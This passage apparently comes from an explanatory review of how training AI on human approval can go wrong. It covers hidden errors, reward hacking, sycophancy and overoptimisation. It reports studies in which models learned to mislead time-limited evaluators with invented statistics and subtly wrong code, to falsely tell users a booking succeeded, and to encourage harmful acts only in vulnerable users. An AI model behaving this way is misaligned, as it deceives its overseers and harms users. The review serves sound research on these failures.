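The comparisons determine V for every log, up to an added constant. But a change to the return function affects neither V nor the comparisons if it averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every log. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the *ambiguity* of the return function. They include only changes that different rewards for individual states could produce, since returns in the model are sums of those rewards.

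The CUDA example is ambiguous in this way. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two equally likely, then adding 100 to the value of a success with suppression and subtracting 100 from the value of a success without it leaves V unchanged. Under this altered return function, the assistant should always suppress errors, yet even a learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs perfectly can't tell it from the true one. As in a hopeless game, the two return functions produce the same feedback but call for different actions.

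The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Only the log that shows Python alone has two explanations, and the learner can work out the value of each from other logs. A failed NumPy installation without Python is worth 1 unit less than doing nothing, so a failure lowers the value by 1 unit. Adding that unit to the value of "Python, then a failed NumPy installation" gives the value of Python alone. If the evaluator values the unclear log 0.5 units above this and thinks a quiet success is 10% likely, a quiet success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 units more than Python alone. This reasoning assumes that rewards add up, so that a failure lowers the value by the same amount with or without Python.

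Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four simulated cases. They trained reward models on the exact probabilities of a simulated evaluator's choices, first by standard RLHF and then with the evaluator's beliefs built in. They then computed the best policy for each reward model.

| Case | Standard RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | hides errors | hides errors | install openly |
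| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | installs openly | stops | stop |
| NumPy, 90% trust | stops | installs quietly | install quietly |
| NumPy, 10% trust | uses verbose logging | installs quietly | install quietly |

Modelling the beliefs fixed three of the four cases. One of these was the second CUDA case, where the theory predicts that some ambiguity remains, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. The two NumPy cases are therefore better evidence, but they show only that the method works in a very small world when someone supplies the exact beliefs.

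If there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but how small is small enough depends on the case. In the NumPy example, a learner that assumed 11% trust instead of the true 10% would put the value of a quiet success at about 4.5 units instead of 5, but one that assumed 5% would put it at 10. If ambiguity remains, even knowing the beliefs exactly may not help. Lang and colleagues describe a case in which some return functions that fit all the comparisons lead to worse behaviour than maximising apparent return.

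They also suggest approaches that would not require a full model of the evaluator's beliefs. Evaluators could inspect a few histories in full, which takes more effort, or question the agent about what they can't see. Questioning the agent depends on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows), which is still an unsolved problem.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The claim that RLHF maximises apparent return requires that each history always produces the same observations. Suppose instead that one course of action produces a log that looks 10 units better than a rival's half the time and 2 units worse the other half, so that it looks 4 units better on average. Under Bradley-Terry it wins nearly all the comparisons of the first kind and 12% of the second, or 56% overall, so standard RLHF would estimate its advantage at only 0.24 units. RLHF is then no longer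 maximising average apparent return, and the theorem does not apply. This doesn't make the result any safer, because the evaluator still can't see everything and the reward model now also misestimates average apparent return from the evaluator's choices.

The model also assumes a single evaluator with fixed values, whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Lang and colleagues regard this as generous to RLHF, because such an evaluator's comparisons would be enough to determine the best policy if the evaluator could observe everything. In real groups of evaluators, disagreement adds to the problems caused by limited observation. *RLHS* (2025) points out that the model also counts utility only during the interaction, not how users fare afterwards.

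The model assumes that the evaluator's beliefs about what a log means don't depend on the agent's policy. If the evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, apparent return would equal true return on average. In the first CUDA example, an evaluator who knows that the assistant always hides errors will read every silent log as a failure and value it at −5. The apparent return of hiding errors is then the average of 11 and −5, which is 3, the same as its true return. Such an evaluator could give correct feedback without looking at any logs, because they could calculate the policy's expected return directly.

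An evaluator with accurate general knowledge still needs evidence about the particular case. Emmons imagines a robot that washes dishes in a room without a camera. The evaluator may know exactly how likely robots are to wash dishes well, but that estimate stays the same whatever this robot does in the room. The robot could bring out a clean porcelain plate to show the evaluator, at the risk of dropping it.

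Learning what the agent usually does is not enough for evaluators either. As Filan pointed out, their beliefs shape the agent's training, and the trained agent may no longer match those beliefs. Take the CUDA example with a 10% chance of success. An evaluator who expects the assistant to stop after the drivers will assume that a silent log means it stopped. The evaluator then scores a hidden attempt at 2 on average and stopping at 1, so the assistant learns to hide errors. If the evaluator notices this and starts treating every silent log as a hidden failure, stopping scores −5, a hidden attempt averages −3.4 and an open attempt averages −2.5, so the assistant learns to install openly.

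After that, the evaluator sees no more silent logs that could correct their suspicion. The evaluator is right about everything the assistant actually does, yet the assistant's policy is 3.5 units worse than stopping. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to know how to interpret a silent log from each policy the assistant might adopt, including policies it has not yet tried. Emmons said that the team had discussed strategically choosing how the evaluator forms beliefs, so that training would produce a better policy, but had not analysed how training reaches such an equilibrium.

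### Beliefs and values behind the same choices

If nobody knows the evaluator's beliefs, the learner has to infer both beliefs and values from the same choices. In the CUDA example, the evaluator values a silent log at 1 − q(5 + r), where q is their suspicion and r is their extra dislike of hidden failures. An evaluator with q = 0.5 and r = 1 values it at −2, as does a second with q = 0.3 and r = 5 and a third with q = 0.6 and r = 0. These three evaluators would make the same choices in every comparison. But when CUDA installs successfully half the time, hiding errors has a true return of 3 units for the first, 1 for the second and 3.5 for the third.

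*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general result. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. Even if a learner knows exactly what someone would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour given a suitable planner. The person might want nothing and act from habit, want to do exactly what they do, or want the opposite and always choose the option they like least. As a result, whatever the learner does on the person's behalf, some reward function fits the evidence and makes the learner's regret at least half of the largest possible.

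Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists often do, does not help here. A program that reproduces the person's behaviour needs only a few more instructions to express one of the odd accounts above, so those accounts are about as simple as any account can be. A believable account also has to specify which actions are mistakes, which they argue makes it more complex. This last step is questionable, because the believable account might itself be the shortest way to generate the behaviour.

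Another of their arguments does not depend on that step. Reversing both parts of the believable account gives one in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. This reversed account fits the same behaviour, and its description is hardly any longer. A preference for simplicity could therefore favour the believable account only by a tiny margin, even though acting on the reversed one would be a disaster for the person.

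The learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, such as assumptions about what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree on when someone is acting irrationally. For the manager who picks research reports, one might assume that choices made after checking the sources reflect their values better than choices made after reading the summary. That seems sensible, but the manager's picks can't establish it. Someone has to decide that a choice based on the summary is a mistake and not a different preference.

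### Modelling what evaluators believe

Even with suitable assumptions, nobody could write down an evaluator's probabilities for every possible history of a complex task, and people presumably don't have such probabilities. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a more realistic description. It assumes that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. A history's return is the sum, over all features, of each feature's strength times how much the evaluator values it. The evaluator judges the history by the same formula, but uses the strengths they believe the features have.

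Suppose a manager cares about clear writing and sound research, and judges the research by counting citations. The manager values a clear report with many citations at 5 units, a clear report with none at 2, and an unclear report with none at 0. A learner that knows how the manager judges research can infer that clarity is worth 2 and sound research is worth 3. It can then work out that a clear report padded with irrelevant citations is worth 2, although the manager values it at 5. The extra 3 units are for sound research that the manager mistakenly believes the report contains.

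This works because the manager's beliefs about the two features vary separately. If they took clear writing as proof of sound research, they would always believe that both features were present or that neither was, and the learner could infer only that the two together are worth 5. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations vary in enough ways to cover the combinations of features that can occur. The same approach applies to evaluators who see everything but lack the skill to judge it, like someone reading a proof they can't follow.

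The learner still needs to know the features and the beliefs. Li and colleagues object to earlier belief models because someone must specify the belief states by hand, and these states do not carry over to open-ended tasks. Lang and Forré try to avoid this problem by showing that the learner's features need not match the person's. A larger set will do, provided that it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and that its own ambiguity disappears. They suggest taking such a set from the internal representations of a large AI model. They did not test this proposal experimentally, and it would fail if those representations did not capture how a particular evaluator misreads what they see.

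Evaluators' beliefs about the agent's abilities matter too, as well as their beliefs about what happened. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study beliefs about abilities in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. An evaluator who watches full videos of both drives may still prefer the cliff road because they assume that the car will always drive perfectly. If the car trained on that preference sometimes makes mistakes, it could go over the edge.

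In Dandekar and colleagues' preference model, people judge an action by how well things would go if the agent then behaved as they expect. Suppose a risky move leads to a gain or a loss of equal size, depending on the agent's next decision, and a safe move leads to neither. An evaluator who expects the agent to decide correctly 90% of the time will prefer the risky move. If the agent decides correctly only 40% of the time after training, the safe move would have been better. An evaluator who underrates a capable agent makes the opposite mistake and teaches it to be too cautious. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much such a disagreement can reduce the agent's return. In their simulations, performance was usually best when evaluators' beliefs were close to the ideal ones, and often worse when evaluators assumed a perfect agent.

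Dandekar and colleagues also ran a study in which priming people with different ideas of an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Developers may therefore be able to improve feedback by telling evaluators what the agent can and can't do. But the ideal beliefs in the theory are those that lead to the best policy after training, and working them out may require knowledge of the environment and the learning process that nobody has when evaluation begins. The paper uses these beliefs as a theoretical reference point and does not propose estimating them in practice.

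## When does stronger optimization for approval reduce true utility?

An evaluator's approval of a piece of work equals the work's true utility plus an error, which may be positive or negative. Whether pursuing approval harder increases true utility depends on how large the errors can get and whether they favour good work or bad.

Suppose the research assistant writes many drafts of a market report and submits the one with the highest approval. Developers call this *best-of-N sampling* and usually use a reward model to choose the draft. True utility across drafts follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average result for three kinds of error.

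| Error | Best of 100: approval | Best of 100: true utility | Best of 10,000: approval | Best of 10,000: true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of utility, normal, equal spread | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Independent of utility, heavy-tailed | 13 | 0.4 | 125 | 0.04 |
| Normal, lower for better drafts | 4.0 | −0.3 | 6.2 | −0.5 |

In the first row, utility and error each have a variance of 1, so approval has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top draft's approval is on average about 3.5 above the mean. Utility and error contribute equally to approval, so on average half of that 3.5 is error. The manager gets a report that is worse than its approval suggests but still much better than a random draft.

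The errors in the second row follow a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. About one draft in 200 has an error above 10, and one in 20,000 has an error above 100. The winner is usually the draft with the largest error, and its utility is close to that of a random draft. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with independent errors of this kind, expected utility falls back to the average as selection gets stronger. Expected utility instead keeps rising if the errors are independent and have thin enough tails, and utility has no upper limit.

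In the third row, the error has a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.6 with utility. Such errors could arise if the worst drafts had the best-hidden faults, as in deceptive inflation. The *covariance* of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of utility with approval is the variance of utility, 1, plus the covariance of utility with error, −1.2. The total is −0.2, so drafts with higher approval are worse on average. Dividing by approval's standard deviation of 1.61 and multiplying by 2.5 gives the −0.3 in the table.

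Stronger optimization for approval reduces true utility only if the error falls by more than one unit, on average, for each unit that utility rises. A negative correlation between error and utility does not guarantee this. With a correlation of −0.4, the error would fall by only 0.8 units, and choosing the most approved draft would still help.

*Goodhart's law* is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The wording dates from the 1990s, but the idea appears in earlier work, including a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. All three rows fit the law because the winner's approval always overstates its utility, but pursuing approval does worse than picking at random only in the third row.

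### Weak and strong selection

When utility and approval don't follow normal curves, the sign of their covariance settles only what a little optimisation does. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give exact formulas for how optimisation changes the average of any property g of a model's answers, which could be true utility or a bad habit. For RLHF with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and assuming that training finds the best policy,

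change in g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / average of exp(βr),

where r is the reward model's score, β is the strength of optimisation, and the covariance and average are over the starting model's answers. When β is small, exp(βr) is roughly 1 + βr, so the sign of the covariance between g and r decides the direction. As β grows, the highest scores count for more and more. The formula for best-of-N sampling has the same form, with exp(βr) replaced by a power of the answer's rank.

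Suppose 50% of drafts are thin, 49% are thorough, and 1% are full of impressive but misleading figures. Their approval scores are 0, 1 and 2, and their true utilities are 0, 1 and −1. Approval and utility have a positive covariance because nearly all the variation is between thin and thorough drafts. A random draft has an average utility of 0.48, and the most approved of five averages 0.87. But the most approved of 100 averages −0.27, because 100 drafts include at least one misleading draft 63% of the time, and a misleading draft always gets the highest approval.

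### Effort moves to what is measured

An agent can also respond to approval by changing where it puts its effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled employees who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If pay depends on the measured tasks, employees take effort away from the rest. This can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and employees respond strongly to bonuses.

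Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting gaps in the evaluation instead of doing what the designers wanted. Wang and Huang start from five axioms:

1. Quality has at least two dimensions, such as clear writing and sound research.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
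3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited resources.
5. When an agent can combine tools, each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does some fixed share of the pairs of tools.

They also assume that the agent behaves as if each dimension had the weight

- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)w if it does not

where w is the dimension's true importance, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour.

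Suppose the assistant has 10 hours for a report. Clarity and research matter equally, and each adds the square root of the hours spent on it to true utility. The best split is 5 hours each, which gives a true utility of 4.47. If the manager evaluates only clarity, with r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the weights are 1 for clarity and 0.5 for research. The assistant then spends 8 hours on clarity and 2 on research, and true utility is 4.24. As λ approaches 1, the assistant spends nearly all its time on clarity and true utility falls towards 3.16.

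Wang and Huang prove that, if λ is above zero, the agent puts too little effort into at least some of the dimensions that the evaluation misses, and true utility is below the achievable maximum. They say this holds for any training method, but their proof doesn't examine specific methods, which enter it only through λ and r. A method that brought λ to zero would cause no distortion, and experiments would have to show whether any method can do that.

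An evaluator that gives only one overall score doesn't necessarily distort effort. Wang and Huang count such an evaluator as covering a single dimension, however sophisticated it is. But if the manager's score were clarity plus research, equally weighted, the assistant would split its time evenly and write the best possible report. Their proof that limited evaluation distorts effort requires some important dimension to have no effect on the score. That is plausible for most open-ended work, but it doesn't follow from the evaluator giving only one number.

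Wang and Huang suggest that developers compute a *distortion index* before releasing a model, dividing the agent's weight on each dimension by the true weight. An index has to be compared with those of the other dimensions that compete for the same effort, so Wang and Huang are wrong to state that the agent neglects any evaluated dimension with an index below 1. In the example, if r were 0.8, clarity would have an index of 0.9, but the assistant would still spend 7.6 hours on it instead of the ideal 5, because the index for research is only 0.5.

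The fifth axiom is about agents that use many tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds a dimension, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. Developers who evaluate five dimensions per tool would then cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as the number of tools grows, but in their model this depends on λ. With equal weights and square roots as before, an agent with λ close to 1 loses about 5% of the achievable utility with 10 tools and 69% with 100. With λ = 0.5, it loses 1% and 3.5%, and the loss shrinks again as more tools are added, because the evaluated dimensions become too small a share of the total for the agent to put much of its effort into them.

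They also conjecture, with only a partial argument, that agents above some level of capability would put effort into making their work harder to evaluate.

### How RLHF can amplify sycophancy

*Sycophancy* here means agreeing with a user's false belief, a fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. Shapira and colleagues apply their formula to it by setting g to 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. RLHF then makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(βr) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. With weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common when agreeing answers have the higher average score.

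Strong optimisation for approval can reverse the effect of light optimisation. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 4. Agreeing answers average 0.4, less than corrections, so light training discourages them. But stronger training favours the charming ones, because they score higher than corrections.

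| Strength of optimisation, β | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 19% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 91% |

The effect also depends on how unsure the starting model is. If it never agreed with the mistake, training would have no agreeing answers to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's preference for agreement to people's comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model gives agreement a higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive. That average can be negative even when people choose the agreeing answer more often than not. For example, if the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten but 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds are slightly negative.

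To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N sampling became more sycophantic as N grew, and on the rest it became less sycophantic. This supports the predicted direction, but the model had been told which side to take in the scored answers, and its spontaneous answers might score differently.

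Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of each answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

(1/β) × log(average exp(βr) of agreeing answers / average exp(βr) of correcting answers),

or zero if this is negative. In the example, it is 0.85 at β = 1 and 1.85 at β = 2, and either brings agreement back to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this gives the one closest to what RLHF would otherwise have produced.

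The penalty can't make the model less sycophantic than it was at the start. Applying it requires detecting agreement and knowing which beliefs are false, since penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Detectors also make mistakes, which the model may learn to exploit during training. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

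### How far approval can take a model

In the example with misleading drafts, choosing the best of five helped a great deal. Approval can be a good guide as long as the model stays in the range where approval and utility rise together, so developers try to keep it there by limiting how far it moves from its starting point. They usually measure this distance by the *KL divergence*, which is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it becomes more likely to give answers that were originally unlikely. Best-of-N sampling has a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 for N = 100 and 8.2 for N = 10,000.

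Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of what happens as this distance grows. Human judgments were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the evaluators, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. As they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They called this *overoptimisation*. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

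- d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is no longer the strength of optimisation. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose it using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. The KL penalty, however, only had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. The researchers also used their formula to estimate how much it would help to collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. Dividing the same total distance into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold score, so going from two rounds to four would help only as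 much as going from one to two.

The pattern also appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. This is some experimental evidence that changing the training method doesn't remove the problem.

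Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They assume that the utilities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true utility can't exceed

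σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving a distance K is roughly like choosing the best of e^K answers, and M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers. The smaller of these limits applies, so a developer with little data gains nothing by moving far. More data helps slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

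Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score grew roughly as √(log M), much more slowly than M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker, because the two fit almost equally well for the smallest reward model, and log M fits slightly better when the comparisons contain noise.

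The theory also doesn't explain the decline. The reward model in its proofs makes the best possible use of the comparisons, so optimising against it further can't lower expected utility. Developers can find roughly where further movement stops being useful by matching K to log M, but real reward models make worse mistakes, so a particular one may become misleading sooner.

Limiting how far a model moves from its starting point may not help if errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that the model could then reach any level of approval while hardly moving, and with no gain in utility. It would almost always behave as before, but very occasionally give an enormously overrated answer. The two open reward models they examined seemed to have thin tails. But thin-tailed errors that were independent of utility would not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, so Kwa and colleagues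 think the errors in those experiments probably depended on utility.

Such errors can arise when evaluators approve of progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives an example with three states. An agent waits, say, 100 steps on average before it can reach a halfway point, where it loses 1 unit. From there it can go on to a goal worth 20 and start again, which earns 19 units every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward for the halfway point is +1 instead of −1. Staying there now seems to earn 1 unit per step, while completing the cycle seems to earn only about 0.21, so the agent stays and loses 1 unit per step, the worst possible result. Something similar happened when Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and the agent stopped at the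 top of the ladder.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that optimisation can be too weak or too strong. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward over outcomes will do far worse than an agent with no information, unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. If optimisation is limited, however, even a little information can be enough to beat the uninformed agent, a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*. The theorem about capable agents assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, except in a version where outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. People's preferences are surely more regular than that, so the theorem may greatly overstate how much information a safe reward needs.

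The optimistic theorem shows that a suitable reward and limit exist, but not how to find them. Gao and colleagues could see where the gold score peaked because they had the gold model. A developer who sees only approval would see it keep rising after the gold score had started to fall.

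## What has happened when AI systems were trained on approval?

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They used the method of Christiano and colleagues, in which people give feedback by comparing short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be holding the ball. People who saw the scene from a single angle couldn't tell the difference, so the researchers added thick lines to help them judge depth.

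OpenAI published this as an illustration and gave no figures for how often it happened. It is a clear case of apparent return, because the position that won approval looked right only from the camera's angle, and trial and error was enough to find it. The problem was also easy to fix, because anyone looking from the side could see it. Evaluators may have no equally easy way to check a long written answer or a program.

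### Evaluators with three minutes

Testing whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing requires knowing which answers are right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore used two tasks with known solutions. In the reading task, each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,800 words) and two possible answers, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of a benchmark's tests for each problem, 34 on average.

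The models were small, with seven billion parameters, and learned to imitate good answers before going through RLHF. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of arguments in the same task and one based on users' votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated the evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. The rule matched evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

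People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which answers came from before RLHF and which from after. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer on the reading task. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

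| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares their wrong answers to the same questions. Correctness hardly changed in any of the three setups, so the first two columns show roughly where the extra approval went. Approving another wrong answer raises both approval and evaluators' errors, while approving another right one raises approval and lowers errors. In programming, approval and errors both rose by about 14 points, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. In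 the reading setup that used judgments of the same task, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points, as a share of all answers, and approvals of right ones fell by about 5. Those evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Wen and colleagues read the answers and the evaluators' comments to see what had changed. Before RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and used invented statistics or selective quotations as support. The wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of those tests, even though the tests had not been used in training. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests,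 compared with 58.3% for the program written before RLHF.

Carelessness doesn't explain the errors. Evaluators spent about as long on the answers the model gave after RLHF, and they wrote slightly more tests for its programs. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup. When the researchers trained a model with correctness as the reward, its answers became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning in general.

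The time limit probably matters a lot. Most people need around 15 minutes to read 3,800 words, so evaluators with three minutes had to trust the model's account of a passage they had mostly not read. But the people whose judgments the reward model for the same task was based on had no time limit, and training against that reward model produced the largest rise in errors. So giving the people who supply the training data more time may not be enough.

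A later critique casts doubt on how much of this comes from ordinary RLHF. Micah Carroll, who co-led the next study, reviewed the code with colleagues and reported that serious bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. They did not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. If the critics are right, the human judgments still show that people with limited time can be much worse at judging some wrong answers than others. But those judgments are poor evidence of how often a properly working RLHF pipeline produces convincing wrong answers.

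Wen and colleagues also tried a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Other researchers had used one to detect flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe ranked a bad program as more suspicious than a good one 99.3% of the time. An improved version did hardly better than chance on the programs from RLHF. Perhaps only the deliberately trained model contained an internal sign that its code was wrong, since a model that has drifted into writing plausible but incorrect programs need not represent them as incorrect.

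### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2%

A model usually has no information about the paid evaluators who judge its answers, but users reveal a good deal about themselves in their messages. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also free for the developer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what a model might learn from such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a safety-trained, eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In each round, it talked with users simulated by other language models, and training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

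The researchers built four kinds of conversation in which a user might reward a bad reply:

- A user tells a therapy-style chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes being encouraged.
- A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails where the user can't see it.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and has a good experience in the short term if they do.
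- A user asks a political question that gives away their own opinion.

At first the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, though it tended to agree with users about politics and behaved badly in some conversations about trying something harmful. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use and violence, leave out the risks of harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views. In the booking conversations it falsely told users that their trip was booked, or questioned whether they should travel. The false confirmations closely resemble the CUDA example, where suppressing an error message looks better to the evaluator than reporting a failure. The same pattern appeared with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

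Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so in another set of therapy conversations the researchers made only some users vulnerable, and the rest gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

A small group can have this effect because the model can behave differently with different users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement gains one point of approval from each of them but loses one from everyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower average approval by 0.96 points, so a model that couldn't tell users apart would learn not to do it. A model that can tell them apart can encourage only the vulnerable users, which raises average approval by 0.02 points with no offsetting loss. In most of the experiments, the background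 information made vulnerable users easy to identify by describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, though Williams and colleagues report that the result held without this description.

Standard tests mostly missed the change. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed even when all users gave exploitable ratings, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched the original model's. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. But it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer who looked only at those would have thought the safety training had worked.

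The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to recognise as a fault. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the obviously harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

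Williams and colleagues had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. The reasoning almost always justified encouraging a vulnerable user by appealing to that user's well-being. The researchers point out that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces the reply, so these passages may not show the model's motives.

No real people gave ratings in these experiments. Using real users would have meant repeatedly exposing vulnerable people to a model that was learning to harm them. The researchers also call one of their setups unrealistic, the one in which harmful choices lead to pleasant experiences and better ratings. So the study doesn't show how many real users would reward manipulation. It is much stronger evidence of what happens in training when such users exist, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users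 should expect to have some.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing to ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

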